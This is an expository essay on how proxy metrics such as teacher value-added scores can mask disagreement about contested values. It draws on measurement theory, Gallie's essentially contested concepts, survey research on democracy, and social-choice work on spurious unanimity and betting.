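# Proxy metrics that conceal disagreement about the values they are meant to measure

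## Measures, the things they stand for, and concepts people dispute

A proxy metric is a number that people use in place of something they cannot measure directly. Schools, courts, hospitals and software companies rely partly on such numbers. People who agree to use one may want different things from it, and the difference can go unnoticed as long as everyone looks only at the number.

By 2014, many American states and school districts had begun to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and some used the ratings in decisions about pay, tenure and dismissal. A district cannot observe good teaching directly, as it can a child's height. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought social scientists' terms for this problem to computer science. A construct is what people want to measure but cannot observe directly, here teaching quality. A proxy is the measurable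 quantity they use in its place, here the change in test scores. An operationalisation is the rule for getting from the construct to the proxy, including which tests and pupils to count and how to calculate the change.

### From test scores to a teacher's rating

A teacher's effect on test scores is usually estimated with a value-added model. According to the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014), such a model is meant to predict how much each teacher would add to pupils' scores if all teachers taught comparable pupils under the same conditions. It typically predicts each pupil's score from earlier scores, and sometimes from the pupil's background, then attributes the difference between the class's actual and predicted scores to the teacher, whether positive or negative.

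One commercial system, EVAAS, from the software company SAS, was in wide use across the United States when Jacobs and Wallach examined it. In simplified form, one of its two models treats a pupil's score in a subject as

$$\text{score} = \mu + \sum_t w_t \tau_t + \text{error}$$

Here $\mu$ is the state or district average for that subject, grade and year. The sum runs over the pupil's present and past teachers in the subject, $w_t$ is the share of the teaching that teacher $t$ did, and $\tau_t$ is that teacher's effect on the pupil. Suppose the average is 500 and a pupil scores 515. The model uses the results of the teachers' other pupils to split the extra 15 points among this year's teacher, earlier teachers and chance. Each teacher's estimate starts at the average and moves away from it only as evidence accumulates.

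Jacobs and Wallach list what a district has to assume before it can read the result as a rating of teaching:

- Test scores capture everything that matters about a teacher's effectiveness.
- A pupil's score depends only on the effects of present and past teachers.
- A teacher's effectiveness depends on the effects on all of that teacher's pupils.
- Several teachers may share the teaching of one pupil.
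- A teacher may be effective in one subject and ineffective in another.

The last three are hard to dispute, but the other two are easier to question. One is that only teachers affect scores. The American Statistical Association points to class size, private tutoring and poverty, and reports that most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in scores to teachers. This means that differences between teachers explain a small part of the differences between pupils' scores, not that teachers hardly matter. The other is that scores capture everything, but the association observes that the models give no explicit credit to a teacher who encourages creativity or helps colleagues to teach better.

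How much damage these assumptions do is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure gives meaningful and useful information about its construct. People have to argue for validity with several kinds of evidence: whether the results look plausible, whether they agree with other good measures of the same thing, whether they predict what they should, and what happens when people act on them.

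The evidence on teacher ratings is mixed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. One case proves little, but the American Statistical Association found that such scores have large standard errors even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable. But in a few studies where schools randomly assigned teachers to classes, a teacher's earlier rating still correlated with the new class's gains, though generally at less than 0.5. The ratings therefore carry some information about teaching, along with a lot of noise. Those studies come from districts where the scores had few consequences, and a measure can work differently once careers depend on it.

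Construct validity also has a part that no correlation can establish. In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) divides content validity into two questions: whether people share a coherent understanding of the construct, and whether the operationalisation matches that understanding. Statisticians can work for years on the second question while the first remains unsettled. Jacobs remarks that something gets implemented whether or not anyone has agreed on a definition, and the district publishes its ratings without that agreement.

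### Contested concepts

Sometimes people lack a shared understanding because they have not yet defined their terms. The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that the problem was more fundamental for certain concepts. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with two disagreements about a picture. If one person says that it is painted in oils and another says tempera, they agree about what the words mean and can check. If they argue over whether it is a work of art, they may agree about every brushstroke and still disagree, because they differ over the proper use of "work of art".

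Gallie set four conditions for a concept of this kind. Applying it must credit something with value. The valued thing must have several parts or aspects. People must be able to rank those aspects in different orders of importance without absurdity. The concept must also be open, meaning that new circumstances will change what counts as an achievement in ways nobody can predict. Gallie added a fifth condition, that each person in the dispute knows others contest their use of the word and has some grasp of the criteria those others apply. Democracy was one of his examples. Some people think it means above all the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Others give most importance to every citizen's equal chance to hold office, and a third group to the steady participation of citizens in political life at every level. All three groups can call a country more or less democratic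 and mean it as praise or blame, but they will rank countries differently.

The obvious objection is that such people are merely confused. They use one word for several things, and they would have nothing left to argue about once someone distinguished those things. Gallie considered this objection himself, using an imaginary sport similar to skittles that has no points or judges. Each team's supporters call their team the champions, but one team cultivates speed and another direction. According to the objection, we could settle the dispute by saying that one team is good at fast bowling and the other at straight bowling.

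Gallie replied that the teams are playing one game if two more conditions hold. They must all have derived their styles from a common exemplar, such as an earlier team whose play they all acknowledge as the way to play. It must also be plausible that their rivalry develops that way of playing better than anything else would. Gallie admitted that this defence was "conditional in the extreme", and about democracy he wondered whether the rivalry might simply inflame conflicts that had other causes. The reply is weaker still for teaching. Most people can name a teacher they admired, but it is not obvious that those teachers all belong to the same tradition.

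To test whether a dispute is only about a word, we can ask what disagreement would remain without that word. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what an expression means. *Verbal disputes*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page on critical thinking, gives the example of two teachers arguing over whether Cindy or Betty is the best student. One means the student with the highest average grade, and the other means the student with the most A grades. They would agree about everything if they stopped using the word "best".

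But if the school has one prize to award, the teachers will still disagree after they drop the word "best", because they have to decide which kind of record the school should reward. Chalmers allows that disputes over words matter when something important depends on the word, as it does with "murder" in a court or "torture" in politics. The same is true in a district that pays its good teachers more. Banning the phrase "good teacher" from the boardroom would make the argument clearer, but the board would still have to decide which teachers to pay more.

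This answer establishes less than Gallie wanted. It shows that the disputants differ over something real, but leaves open whether they share a single concept with a special structure, which later philosophers have doubted. Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, points out that "painful" also has several aspects, allows different weightings and stays open to new circumstances, although on Väyrynen's account the word does not itself express an evaluation. People can argue about whether a day of long, mild pain is more painful than a day of short, severe pain, so the structure Gallie described is not unique to values. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a book-length study of Gallie's thesis and its critics, concludes that attempts to make a firm case for such concepts have arguably failed, and looks instead at how people use concepts to persuade one another.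 Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, still defends the older view that imposing one correct definition impoverishes the concept.

A contested concept is an evaluative concept, such as fairness or good teaching, whose proper meaning its users dispute. This modest definition is enough for thinking about proxies, because little in the study of measurement depends on whether the dispute must go on forever.

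The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1972, distinguished a concept from conceptions of it. Suppose a father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind but does not mean only those, and if a child later convinces him that he was wrong about one of them, he will say that his instruction covered the case all along. He has appealed to the concept of fairness and left the children to work out what it requires. If he had told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics, he would have given them one conception of fairness. People share the concept if they agree on many standard cases of unfairness and test doubtful cases against them. They hold different conceptions if they have different theories of what makes the standard cases unfair. John Rawls made the same distinction about justice. *Justice,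 concept of* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, quotes him as saying that people with different conceptions can still agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights. They will differ over which distinctions are arbitrary.

In Dworkin's terms, a law that tells districts to reward good teaching appeals to a concept without laying down a particular conception of it. A formula cannot do this, because it has to give each aspect of teaching some weight, even if that weight is zero. It will therefore favor some conceptions over others even if nobody chose among them. If Gallie's bowling league used a speed gun to pick its champion, it would have an undisputed champion every week, but those who admire straight bowling would lose without anyone having answered their arguments.

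Jacobs and Wallach describe most of the constructs in their examples as relatively uncontested, and the one possible exception they name is the benefit that patients get from a healthcare programme, not the effectiveness of teachers. That seems fair if effectiveness means only the power to raise attainment, but it seems too hasty a judgement about teaching quality in general. A blog post that the National Education Policy Center republished draws on the education scholars Gary Fenstermacher and Virginia Richardson, who distinguish good teaching from successful teaching, and it stresses that good teaching does not automatically lead to successful learning. Only someone who accepts that distinction could think a teacher excellent in a year when the pupils learned little.

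### Three disputes that look alike

Suppose people in the district argue about the ratings. They may be having any of three disputes, which sound similar to outsiders because in each one somebody complains that the score is wrong.

In a dispute about measurement, people agree on the construct, meaning what the measure should capture, but disagree about how to measure it. The union and the superintendent both think good teaching means getting children to read better, but the union wants to average three years of scores and the superintendent wants to use one year's. In a dispute about the construct, people disagree about what to measure. One parent thinks a good teacher is one whose pupils read better by June, while another thinks it is one whose pupils pick up books unasked. In a dispute about facts, people want the same thing but disagree about how the world works. Two board members both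 care about how well children will read as adults, but one believes gains on a fifth-grade test last and the other believes they fade.

Evidence can settle some of these disagreements but not others. The two board members have a belief disagreement, which is about what is true or likely to happen, and researchers could settle it by following the fifth-graders for fifteen years. The union can show that averaging several years makes the estimates steadier, but the American Statistical Association warns that averaging doesn't help teachers whose estimates are too low every year because of the pupils they teach. The two parents have a value disagreement, which is about what is good or worth pursuing. They could have a complete record of every child's reading throughout life and still disagree about which teacher was better. Jacobs and Wallach rely on a similar distinction when they argue that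 debates over mathematical definitions of fairness are really debates about values.

In practice, it is often hard to tell a technical dispute from a dispute about what a measure is for. For someone who wants to know what each teacher contributed, whether to adjust teachers' scores for their pupils' poverty is a technical question. Someone else may want to know whether poor children are getting the education they need, and may object to any adjustment that treats low results as expected. The two could discuss regression variables at length before noticing that they want the scores for different purposes.

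People who accept the same proxy might never notice that they disagree about values. Suppose a school board unanimously adopts a test-score rating. One member wants higher reading scores for their own sake. Another wants children to love books and believes the scores will reflect that. Unlike Gallie's disputants, these two don't know they are in a dispute. They have a hidden disagreement, which is a disagreement about values that does not show because the parties accept the same proxy, wording or decision. They have agreed to compute a number and act on it, but that leaves open what else, if anything, people agree on when they accept the same proxy.

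## Why agreement on a measure is weak evidence of agreement on the goal

When a school board votes unanimously to rate teachers or reading programmes by test scores, it is natural to conclude that its members want the same thing for the children. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Every member ranks the options by test scores.
2. People rank options by what they value.
3. So every member values the same thing.

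People sometimes accept a measure as part of a bargain, so even a unanimous vote for it is weak evidence that they share a goal. Education Next's *The Politics of No Child Left Behind* describes a proposal that reached the floor of the US Senate about two years before that federal school law. Conservatives wanted to combine performance goals with wide state discretion over federal education money. Democrats tended to oppose broad grants, which threatened programmes with specific purposes. The proposal gave 15 states spending discretion as a pilot and let each state define "adequate yearly progress" for itself. A senator could have backed that package to get the pilot started, or to limit it to 15 states, whatever progress the senator wanted schools to make.

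The second premise leaves out beliefs. People rank options by what they value together with what they expect each option to bring about. The board member who wants high scores and the one who wants children to love books both sincerely rank programmes by scores, but the second does so because of a prediction. If that member came to think that test practice puts children off reading, the support for the measure would go, although the member's values would be the same as before. (Philippe Mongin's term "spurious unanimity" covers cases where identical preferences rest on conflicting reasons.)

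Suppose, though, that nobody is bargaining and everybody's predictions are correct. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because two different goals may have moved together in every option the board has looked at. Here are four imaginary reading programmes, of which the board has so far considered only the first three:

| Programme | Gain in test score | Change in books each child reads for pleasure |
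|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 |
| B | 5 | +3 |
| C | 9 | +4 |
| D (daily test drill) | 12 | −2 |

Both members rank C first, then B, then A. They could discuss those three programmes at length without finding anything to disagree about. When a company offers programme D to the district, one member ranks it first of the four and the other ranks it last.

### What the agreed comparisons can establish

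In general terms, let $M$ be the measure, and let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be functions that give each option its value according to the first and second member. Suppose that for every pair of options $x$ and $y$ that they have compared so far,

$$v_1(x) > v_1(y) \iff M(x) > M(y) \iff v_2(x) > v_2(y)$$

Then the two members will make the same choice from any of those options, so we can't use any record of such choices to distinguish $v_1$ from $v_2$. Asking them again, or asking a thousand more people who hold either value, doesn't help.

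Agreement on a ranking is still some evidence of a shared goal, because it rules out any goal that would have put the options in a different order. If the top-ranked programme is the most expensive, for example, nobody who agreed on the ranking can care only about keeping costs down. How much the agreement rules out depends on how the options differ. If ten programmes differ only in how many hours of reading they provide, everyone who thinks more reading is better will rank them in the same order, whatever their reason. A match between two people's rankings is then weak evidence that they share a goal, even though two random orderings of ten programmes would match only about once in 3.6 million tries.

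Economists have studied a version of this problem with a single person. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) ask what an experimenter can learn about someone's preferences by offering pairs of options and recording each choice. At best, the choices reveal preferences among the options in the experiment. If the person's preferences are very different elsewhere, the experimenter cannot find out. In one of their examples, the options are numbers from 0 to 1, the subject always prefers the larger number, and the experimenter offers pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. However many choices the experimenter records, some preference fits all of them yet ranks 0 above 1.

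Chambers and colleagues also work out when the inference succeeds. The options have to be spread closely over the whole range of interest, and the preference has to be continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes in the options don't reverse a clear preference. With only finitely many choices, the experimenter also has to know in advance that some options are better than others, for example that anyone would prefer a basket with more of every good in it. That is reasonable for groceries, but they point out that it is unreasonable in research on school choice, where it would require everyone to rank the schools in the same way. I think this is the main obstacle to applying their result to a disagreement about values, because the inference assumes agreement about what is better, which is what the observer was trying to establish.

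Even a complete ranking of someone's options doesn't show how much more they value one option than the next, and Chambers and colleagues find that the numerical utilities behind a preference are harder to recover than the preference itself. Both board members prefer C to B. But moving from B to C adds four points to the scores and only one book per child, so the two may disagree if C would require the district to give up a school library.

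Sometimes none of this matters in practice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied AI systems that learn a reward function, which is a rule for scoring what the system does, from human choices or demonstrations. If two reward functions lead to exactly the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. They then ask when that is harmless. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for the result that somebody wants to compute from it, such as the best course of action. The data are sufficient if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

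$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

For the school board, $f$ gives a member's ranking of A, B and C, and $g$ gives the programme that the member would buy. If only those three are ever for sale, both members will always buy C, and the board can safely ignore the difference between them. If D is also for sale, the two members will buy different programmes despite ranking A, B and C the same way. The board can therefore use the condition to check whether it is safe to act on the members' agreement, but even when it is safe, the agreement doesn't mean that they share a goal.

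There are two ways to get better evidence of a shared goal. One is to include options, such as D, that the rival conceptions would rank differently. If the members still agree after seeing programmes that raise scores but discourage reading, and others that do the reverse, it is much harder to argue that one of them cares only about scores. The other is to ask for reasons as well as rankings. If both members say that scores matter because they predict a love of books, and that they would drop the scores if the prediction failed, they agree on more than the measure. But people can give the same reason and mean different things by it. Two members who both support a measure "because it is fair" may have different ideas of fairness, so their shared reason may hide a disagreement just as a shared measure can.

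### Divergence and misalignment

Psychologists and computer scientists have terms for describing agreement that is only superficial. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) defines divergence as the distance between two people's judgements of the same thing. If Galileo had given a probability of 0.95 to the claim that the sun is the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban VIII had given it 0.05, their divergence would have been 0.9. Misalignment is a difference in how two people represent the thing they are judging. Researchers typically measure it by asking each person how similar pairs of items are and correlating the two sets of answers. Two people whose sensations of colour differ still count as aligned if both find red closer to purple than to green.

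Early sun-centred and Earth-centred models made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Oktar and colleagues observe that anyone who had compared Galileo and the Pope only on such predictions, for example whether an eclipse would occur on a given date, would have concluded that they agreed about the solar system. These predictions correspond to programmes A, B and C. Distinguishing the models required observing the phases of Venus, on which their predictions differed.

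Their second example is compulsory vaccination. One person may think of vaccines as the product of scientific research and another as the product of companies seeking profit. If each trusts the institutions they have in mind, both may support a mandate. Conversely, two people may both credit scientific research with developing vaccines but disagree about the mandate because only one of them trusts academic research. An interviewer who asked this second pair only where vaccines come from would find that they agree, and could not explain why they disagree about the mandate.

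A single question can give a rough estimate of divergence, but Oktar and colleagues say that estimating misalignment requires at least a range of judgements. For example, agreement about one loan applicant would tell you little about how an adviser thinks about loans. To find that out, you would look at how the adviser's recommendations change as applicants' credit scores rise.

Misalignment can exist without a disagreement about values. Galileo and the Pope disagreed about beliefs, as do people who differ over who develops vaccines. The standard measure, which correlates people's similarity judgements, can also miss a difference in values. Two board members may agree perfectly about which teachers resemble which, while one admires the strict teachers and the other admires the relaxed ones. Oktar and colleagues count moral commitments as part of a representation, but they acknowledge that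 any practical test covers only some of its parts. A test would detect the board members' difference only if someone had chosen to include their values in it.

People don't seem to be good at noticing such differences unprompted. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Half the participants judged animals and the other half judged politicians. Each question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the differences between people. From the patterns of answers, Marti and colleagues estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Participants also generally overestimated how many others would agree with them. These differences are small, and people with different ideas of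 a finch can still point to the same birds. But assuming that others share one's concepts could do more harm with a word like "democracy".

### What people mean when they endorse democracy

Political scientists have long measured how much a country's citizens want democracy by the share who say they support it. Welzel and Kirsch (2017), in *Democracy Misunderstood*, point out that this assumes people in different countries "have the same thing in mind". They cite earlier research that found between 80% and 90% support in Zimbabwe, Azerbaijan and Morocco, and that classified none of the three as a democracy.

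Their own evidence comes from the sixth round of the World Values Survey, which interviewed roughly 75,000 people in 60 countries between 2010 and 2014. Respondents rated how essential various things are to democracy, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (definitely). Welzel and Kirsch concentrate on three liberal items and three authoritarian ones:

| Proposed characteristic of democracy | Share who rated it 8 or higher |
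|---|---|
| People choose leaders in free elections | 67% |
| Women have the same rights as men | 65% |
| Civil rights protect people from state oppression | 56% |
| People obey their rulers | 37% |
| The army takes over from an incompetent government | 21% |
| Religious authorities have the final say on what laws mean | 18% |

Welzel and Kirsch converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and more than a fifth of respondents scored above 0.6 on both the liberal and the authoritarian items. Country averages on the authoritarian items ranged from 0.16 in Germany and Sweden to 0.85 in Egypt and Pakistan. In Japan, people who favored the liberal items tended to reject the authoritarian ones (a correlation of −0.41), while in India they tended to accept both (0.45).

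Welzel and Kirsch call the authoritarian answers misunderstandings, which takes a side in the dispute over what democracy means. The journal version, *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018), has a milder abstract, in which people understand democracy in "ambiguous" ways. The choice of word doesn't change the percentages. I am more worried about the rating scale, because it lets respondents call everything essential. Some of those who scored high on both sets may just have been agreeable, and some may have taken obedience to rulers to mean obeying the law. Welzel and Kirsch checked for careless answers and judged the problem minor, although contradictory answers were somewhat more common in countries with high authoritarian scores.

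A later experiment avoided that problem by making people choose, and its results were very different. For *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung surveyed 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States between May and September 2023. Three times, each person saw two imaginary countries, described by nine randomly set attributes, and said which was more democratic. Because the attributes varied independently, a country could have free elections but weak civil liberties, a combination that respondents might otherwise have ruled out.

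People were 17 percentage points more likely to choose a country as the more democratic one if it had free and fair elections than if it had no elections. Strong civil liberties added about 16 points, equal rights for men and women 14, and relative economic equality 10. Elections and civil liberties were among the top three attributes in all six countries, including Egypt, which had one of the highest authoritarian scores in the earlier survey. Whether citizens obeyed the government made little difference.

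This is better evidence of what the word means to people than a set of separate ratings, and it counts against the more dramatic reading of Welzel and Kirsch. But the results are averages, so an effect of 17 points could mean that everyone gives elections moderate weight, or that half the respondents give them great weight and the rest give them none. Chu and colleagues found similar results across age, sex, education, minority status and political leaning, which makes a deep split less likely, though respondents could still be divided in a way unrelated to these characteristics.

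People who agree about which countries are democratic may still want democracy for different purposes. For the Democracy Perception Index, the research company Nira Data interviewed more than 94,000 people in 98 countries in March and April 2026 (Democracy Without Borders, *Survey*, 2026). More than two thirds said it was very important to have democracy in their country. When asked for democracy's main purpose, respondents most often chose improving living standards and well-being in 62% of the countries, a fair and peaceful society in 18%, freely choosing the government in 10%, and protecting individual rights and freedoms in 9%.

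Those figures count countries by their most popular answer, so they don't show how divided people were within each country, and someone who picks living standards may care about rights almost as much. But they fit with the experiment better than they first appear to, because people can use elections and civil liberties to recognise a democracy and still hope to get different things from it. Someone who mainly wants prosperity and someone who mainly wants to choose the government could give identical answers in the experiment but disagree about a government that offers faster growth in return for postponing an election.

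## Unanimous choices made for opposite reasons

Economists who compare policies usually assume the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. The weak version applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option. The strong version also allows some people to be indifferent, as long as at least one person prefers that option and nobody prefers the other. The principle seems hard to dispute because it applies only when nobody disagrees.

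Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objected that the Pareto principle ignores people's reasons for their preferences. The paper dates from 1997 and had influenced other economists long before it was published. Mongin considered an observer, such as a government adviser, who wants to judge what is best for a society by relying only on what its members think. Their preferences alone don't give the adviser a reason to rank one option above another, because people can prefer things that are bad for them, as many smokers prefer to keep smoking. The adviser therefore has to look at the reasons behind the preferences. The adviser can adopt these reasons if they agree, but if they conflict, choosing between them requires a further principle, and the adviser is no longer relying on unanimity. Mongin concluded only that people's agreement then leaves the question open,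 not that the adviser should oppose what everyone wants.

### The bridge

Mongin describes a poor country, L, with old crafts, simple farming that does little harm to the environment, and a peaceful way of life. Across the river is T, which has grown rich quickly in ways that damaged its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people of L agree. One group in L thinks the old way of life is backward and expects goods, people and techniques from T to end it within a generation. The other group loves the old way of life and thinks L is too small to interest T's businesses, so the bridge will add a little convenience and change nothing else. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation should not use their agreement to justify paying for it. If the second group is wrong about T's businesses, the bridge it supported will end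 the way of life it wanted to keep.

Mongin also put the example into algebra. Let $E$ be the event that T's businesses move in, and $E^c$ the event that they don't. Let $c$ be the outcome in which the old way of life ends, and $c'$ the outcome in which it survives. Person $i$ gives $E$ the probability $P_i(E)$ and each outcome a utility $U_i$. Person 1 thinks $E$ more likely than not and prefers $c$, while Person 2 thinks $E$ less likely than not and prefers $c'$.

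Now compare two projects. Project $a$ leads to $c$ if $E$ happens and to $c'$ if it doesn't, while project $b$ does the reverse. To find what a project is worth to someone, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Subtracting the worth of $b$ from the worth of $a$ gives

$$\big[P_i(E) - P_i(E^c)\big] \times \big[U_i(c) - U_i(c')\big]$$

Both brackets are positive for person 1 and negative for person 2, so their product is positive for both people and both prefer $a$. Suppose person 1 gives $E$ a probability of 0.8 and values $c$ at 10 and $c'$ at 0, while person 2 gives $E$ a probability of 0.2 and values $c$ at 0 and $c'$ at 10. Each then expects 8 from project $a$ and 2 from project $b$, so an adviser who saw only those totals would think the two people were alike.

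Mongin showed that any difference in two people's probabilities, however small, is enough to produce such cases, provided they also rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. He worked within Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, in which events can be divided as finely as one likes. For example, if one person puts the chance of rain at 70% and another at 60%, both think rain more likely than not. Now consider the event that it rains and a fair spinner stops on red, where red covers 77% of the dial. The first person gives this combined event a probability of about 54% and the second about 46%, so only the first thinks it more likely than not. There are infinitely many such cases, although we can't infer from this how often a real committee faces one.

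### From a duel to a metric

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, gave a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability $p$ therefore expects

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-5) = 6p - 5$$

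This is better than no duel if $p$ is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. Both men may sincerely put their own chances at 90%. But one man's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so they cannot both be right. Whatever the true probability, their expected values add up to −4.

Someone who would gain $G$ by winning a contest and lose $L$ by losing it will accept when they think their chance of winning is above $L/(G+L)$. If the loss is at least as large as the gain, this threshold is at least one half, so two opponents will both accept only if their beliefs about their chances contradict each other. If the gain is larger, both could accept while agreeing that their chances are even.

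The same thing can happen when two groups adopt a metric. Suppose a school district splits its reading budget between phonics drills and school libraries. Half the board wants children to master the basics and the other half wants them to love books. Someone proposes giving the whole budget to whichever programme raises test scores more. If the two halves have the duellists' payoffs, each will vote for the proposal when it is more than 5/6 sure that its own programme will win. If both are that sure, the vote is unanimous, but each side has accepted the metric as a way of beating the other. A visitor would wrongly conclude that the board agrees about what reading lessons are for.

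*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a close parallel, in which some voters want an amendment, others oppose it, and each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Both camps therefore support a two-thirds majority rule. Nakada et al. propose a test of voting rules that does not rely on either camp's confidence. Under every probability distribution the planner considers possible, at least one voter must get the result they want more than half the time. A two-thirds rule can fail even this weak test. If a random five of nine voters support each proposal, every proposal fails because it needs six votes, and each voter gets their way only four times in nine. They would all do better under a rule that always reached the opposite decision.

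People can also build the bet into a machine that acts for them. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, more than the 20 they would get from an even split, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

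Critch and Russell prove a general version of this. Suppose an agent serves several principals, and no change to its policy would look better to one of them without looking worse to another. Over time, the agent gives more weight to the principals whose predictions fit what it observes. The principals all agree to this beforehand because each expects their own predictions to be right.

### Agreement when everyone knows the facts

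So far the agreement has depended on conflicting beliefs as well as conflicting values. Mongin argued that conflicting values can be enough, and changed the bridge example to show it. In the new version, everyone in L knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the traditional way of life to end but don't want the poor to be more comfortable, because they fear that better-off people will demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want the reverse. If each group values the effect it likes at 3 and the effect it dislikes at −1, the bridge is worth 2 to each group, so both support it. Mongin thought that an observer could agree with them only by siding with one group's reasons.

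A vote can also be unanimous although a majority rejects every reason for it. Suppose a three-member board has agreed to fund a test-score rating if the rating serves at least one purpose worth paying for. The members agree about what it will do, but each thinks a different purpose is worth the money:

| | Raising attainment | Exposing unequal schooling | Helping parents choose a school | Fund the rating? |
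|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | Yes, 3 to 0 |

If the board voted on the purposes and followed the results, it would have to reject spending that all its members want.

This table reverses one about three judges in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005). A defendant owes damages only if he had a duty to take care, was negligent, and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different condition, so all three would deny damages. But a majority accepts each condition, so a court that voted on the conditions one at a time would award damages.

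Nehring points out that the judges could avoid the conflict by requiring more than two-thirds of them to accept each condition. The board's equivalent would be to accept any purpose that a third of its members support, which would commit it to three purposes that most of its members reject. This kind of repair often fails. Nehring proves that if a proposal has to meet at least two of four criteria, any method of settling each criterion separately can overturn a unanimous verdict, unless one member decides everything.

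The board's vote is less troubling than the duel, since nobody on the board has voted for something that will turn out badly by their own standards. But the board will have difficulty explaining its vote, because it can't give the public a purpose that most of its members accept. Its members may also disagree about the details. Publishing every school's score matters a great deal to the member who wants to help parents choose, but the member who only wants to raise attainment may see no point in it.

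### Attempts to repair the principle

For choices under uncertainty, Mongin considered counting unanimous preferences only if people also agree about which events are more likely and which outcomes are better. The unanimity in the first bridge vote and the duel would then not count. The restriction would also avoid the consequences of a theorem Mongin published in 1995. The theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, an observer who follows the weak Pareto principle and is rational by the same standard as everyone else has to copy some individual's probabilities or values. With the strong principle, no such observer is possible.

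But Mongin rejected this repair because people can agree about everything it mentions and still be wrong in a way the observer can detect. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in a hundred is white, look at it privately and put it back. An observer who has seen neither ball asks them both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both answer "odd". Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball is almost certainly black. The observer can therefore work out that both balls were white and the total is even. If there were a prize for guessing correctly, both people would bet on odd, with the same probabilities and the same wish to win, so the restricted principle would require the observer to endorse a bet that is certain to lose. The objection holds only until the two people compare answers,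 because both can then work out that the total is even.

Gilboa and colleagues proposed a different restriction in their paper on the duel. Society must respect unanimity only between options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, as with a fair lottery. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's values are a weighted sum of individuals' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities. If the weights are equal and each duellist is 90% sure he will win, society gives each man a 50% chance of winning. It values either man's death at −2, the average of 1 and −5, so it prefers no duel.

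This restriction excludes most policy choices, because people rarely agree on the probabilities. Society then has to rely on the averages, and the theorem doesn't specify the weights. Averaging also fails in Mongin's urn example. Both people think an even total has a 1% chance, so the average is also 1%, although the observer knows that the total is even.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, tried to keep more of the original principle. They required that everyone affected by a change prefer it given their own beliefs, and that there be some single belief under which they would all prefer it. The duel fails the second requirement, because the first man's chance of winning would have to be both above 5/6 and below 1/6.

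A start-up can pass the test even though its backers disagree about its chance of success. Suppose Agnes gives her company a 90% chance of making $10 million but won't risk $1 million of her own on it. Barry gives it only a 30% chance, but he will put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Both would want the deal if they shared Barry's estimate, since he expects to gain $0.8 million on average and she risks none of her own money.

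A regulator could apply this test without knowing what anyone believes, as long as it knew how they valued the outcomes. But the shared belief can be one that nobody holds. A venture might pay only Abigail in one situation, only Bart in another, and both of them well in a third. Abigail is certain of the first situation and Bart of the second. The venture passes the test because of the third, which both think impossible. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller could make a bad bet pass by adding such a situation. They still don't want to restrict the test to beliefs lying between those that people actually hold, because people who disagree may all be wrong.

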